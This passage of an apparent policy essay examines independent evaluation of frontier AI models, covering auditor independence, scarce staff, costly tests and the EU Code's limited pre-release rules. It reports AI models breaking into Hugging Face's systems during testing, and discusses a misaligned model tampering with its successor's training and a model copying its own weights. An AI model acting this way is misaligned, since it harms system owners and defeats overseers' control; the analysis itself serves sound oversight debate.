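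In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent what it called "evaluator shopping", The Decoder reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding and access. For now, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

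Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which a small nonprofit may not be. But it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

Accounting rules on auditor independence would be hard to follow in such a small industry. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. An AI auditor with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and eleven to stay under 10%. The Future of Life Institute's review of the leading developers covered only eight. Auditors could also take other work, or regulators could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest may be necessary.

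Qualified people are scarce too, and many have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. People also move easily between these roles. By the time Ziosi and colleagues published *Trust but Verify*, one of them had joined Anthropic and one of their advisers had joined OpenAI. The same few organisations also serve several developers. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the evidence about both.

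Some tests would remain unaffordable even with more auditors. Axios reported that when EquiStamp's chief executive told one frontier developer that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws, the developer suggested letting its model look for new ones on the open internet. That would have saved the developer money by shifting the risk to everyone whose software the model attacked.

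### Harm before release

Most testing rules were designed around a model's launch, but a model can do harm months earlier. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final snapshot could not have caught such incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company might also try to tamper with the training of its successor, and its success would depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Although Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, the July incident supports it.

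The European Code sets only limited requirements for internal use before release. Signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, but these need not meet the Code's requirements for testing time, reruns or outside evaluators. The full assessment need only be finished before the model goes on the market. A company could therefore follow the Code's launch rules and still use a model internally for weeks after only light tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

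The Code does require signatories to report serious incidents at any stage. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, within five days of learning that the model was involved. These reports help after something has gone wrong, but they can't reveal that a developer got a worrying test result and repeated the test until the model passed.

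Moving oversight earlier makes the other problems worse. Auditors need access to training methods and unreleased models, which are the secrets companies guard most closely, and they need it for months instead of weeks. The same few specialists also have more model snapshots to examine. But an evaluator working inside the company during training can learn of a bad result before anyone decides whether to rerun the test. METR has come closest to this at Anthropic, where its access lasts only as long as Anthropic agrees to it.
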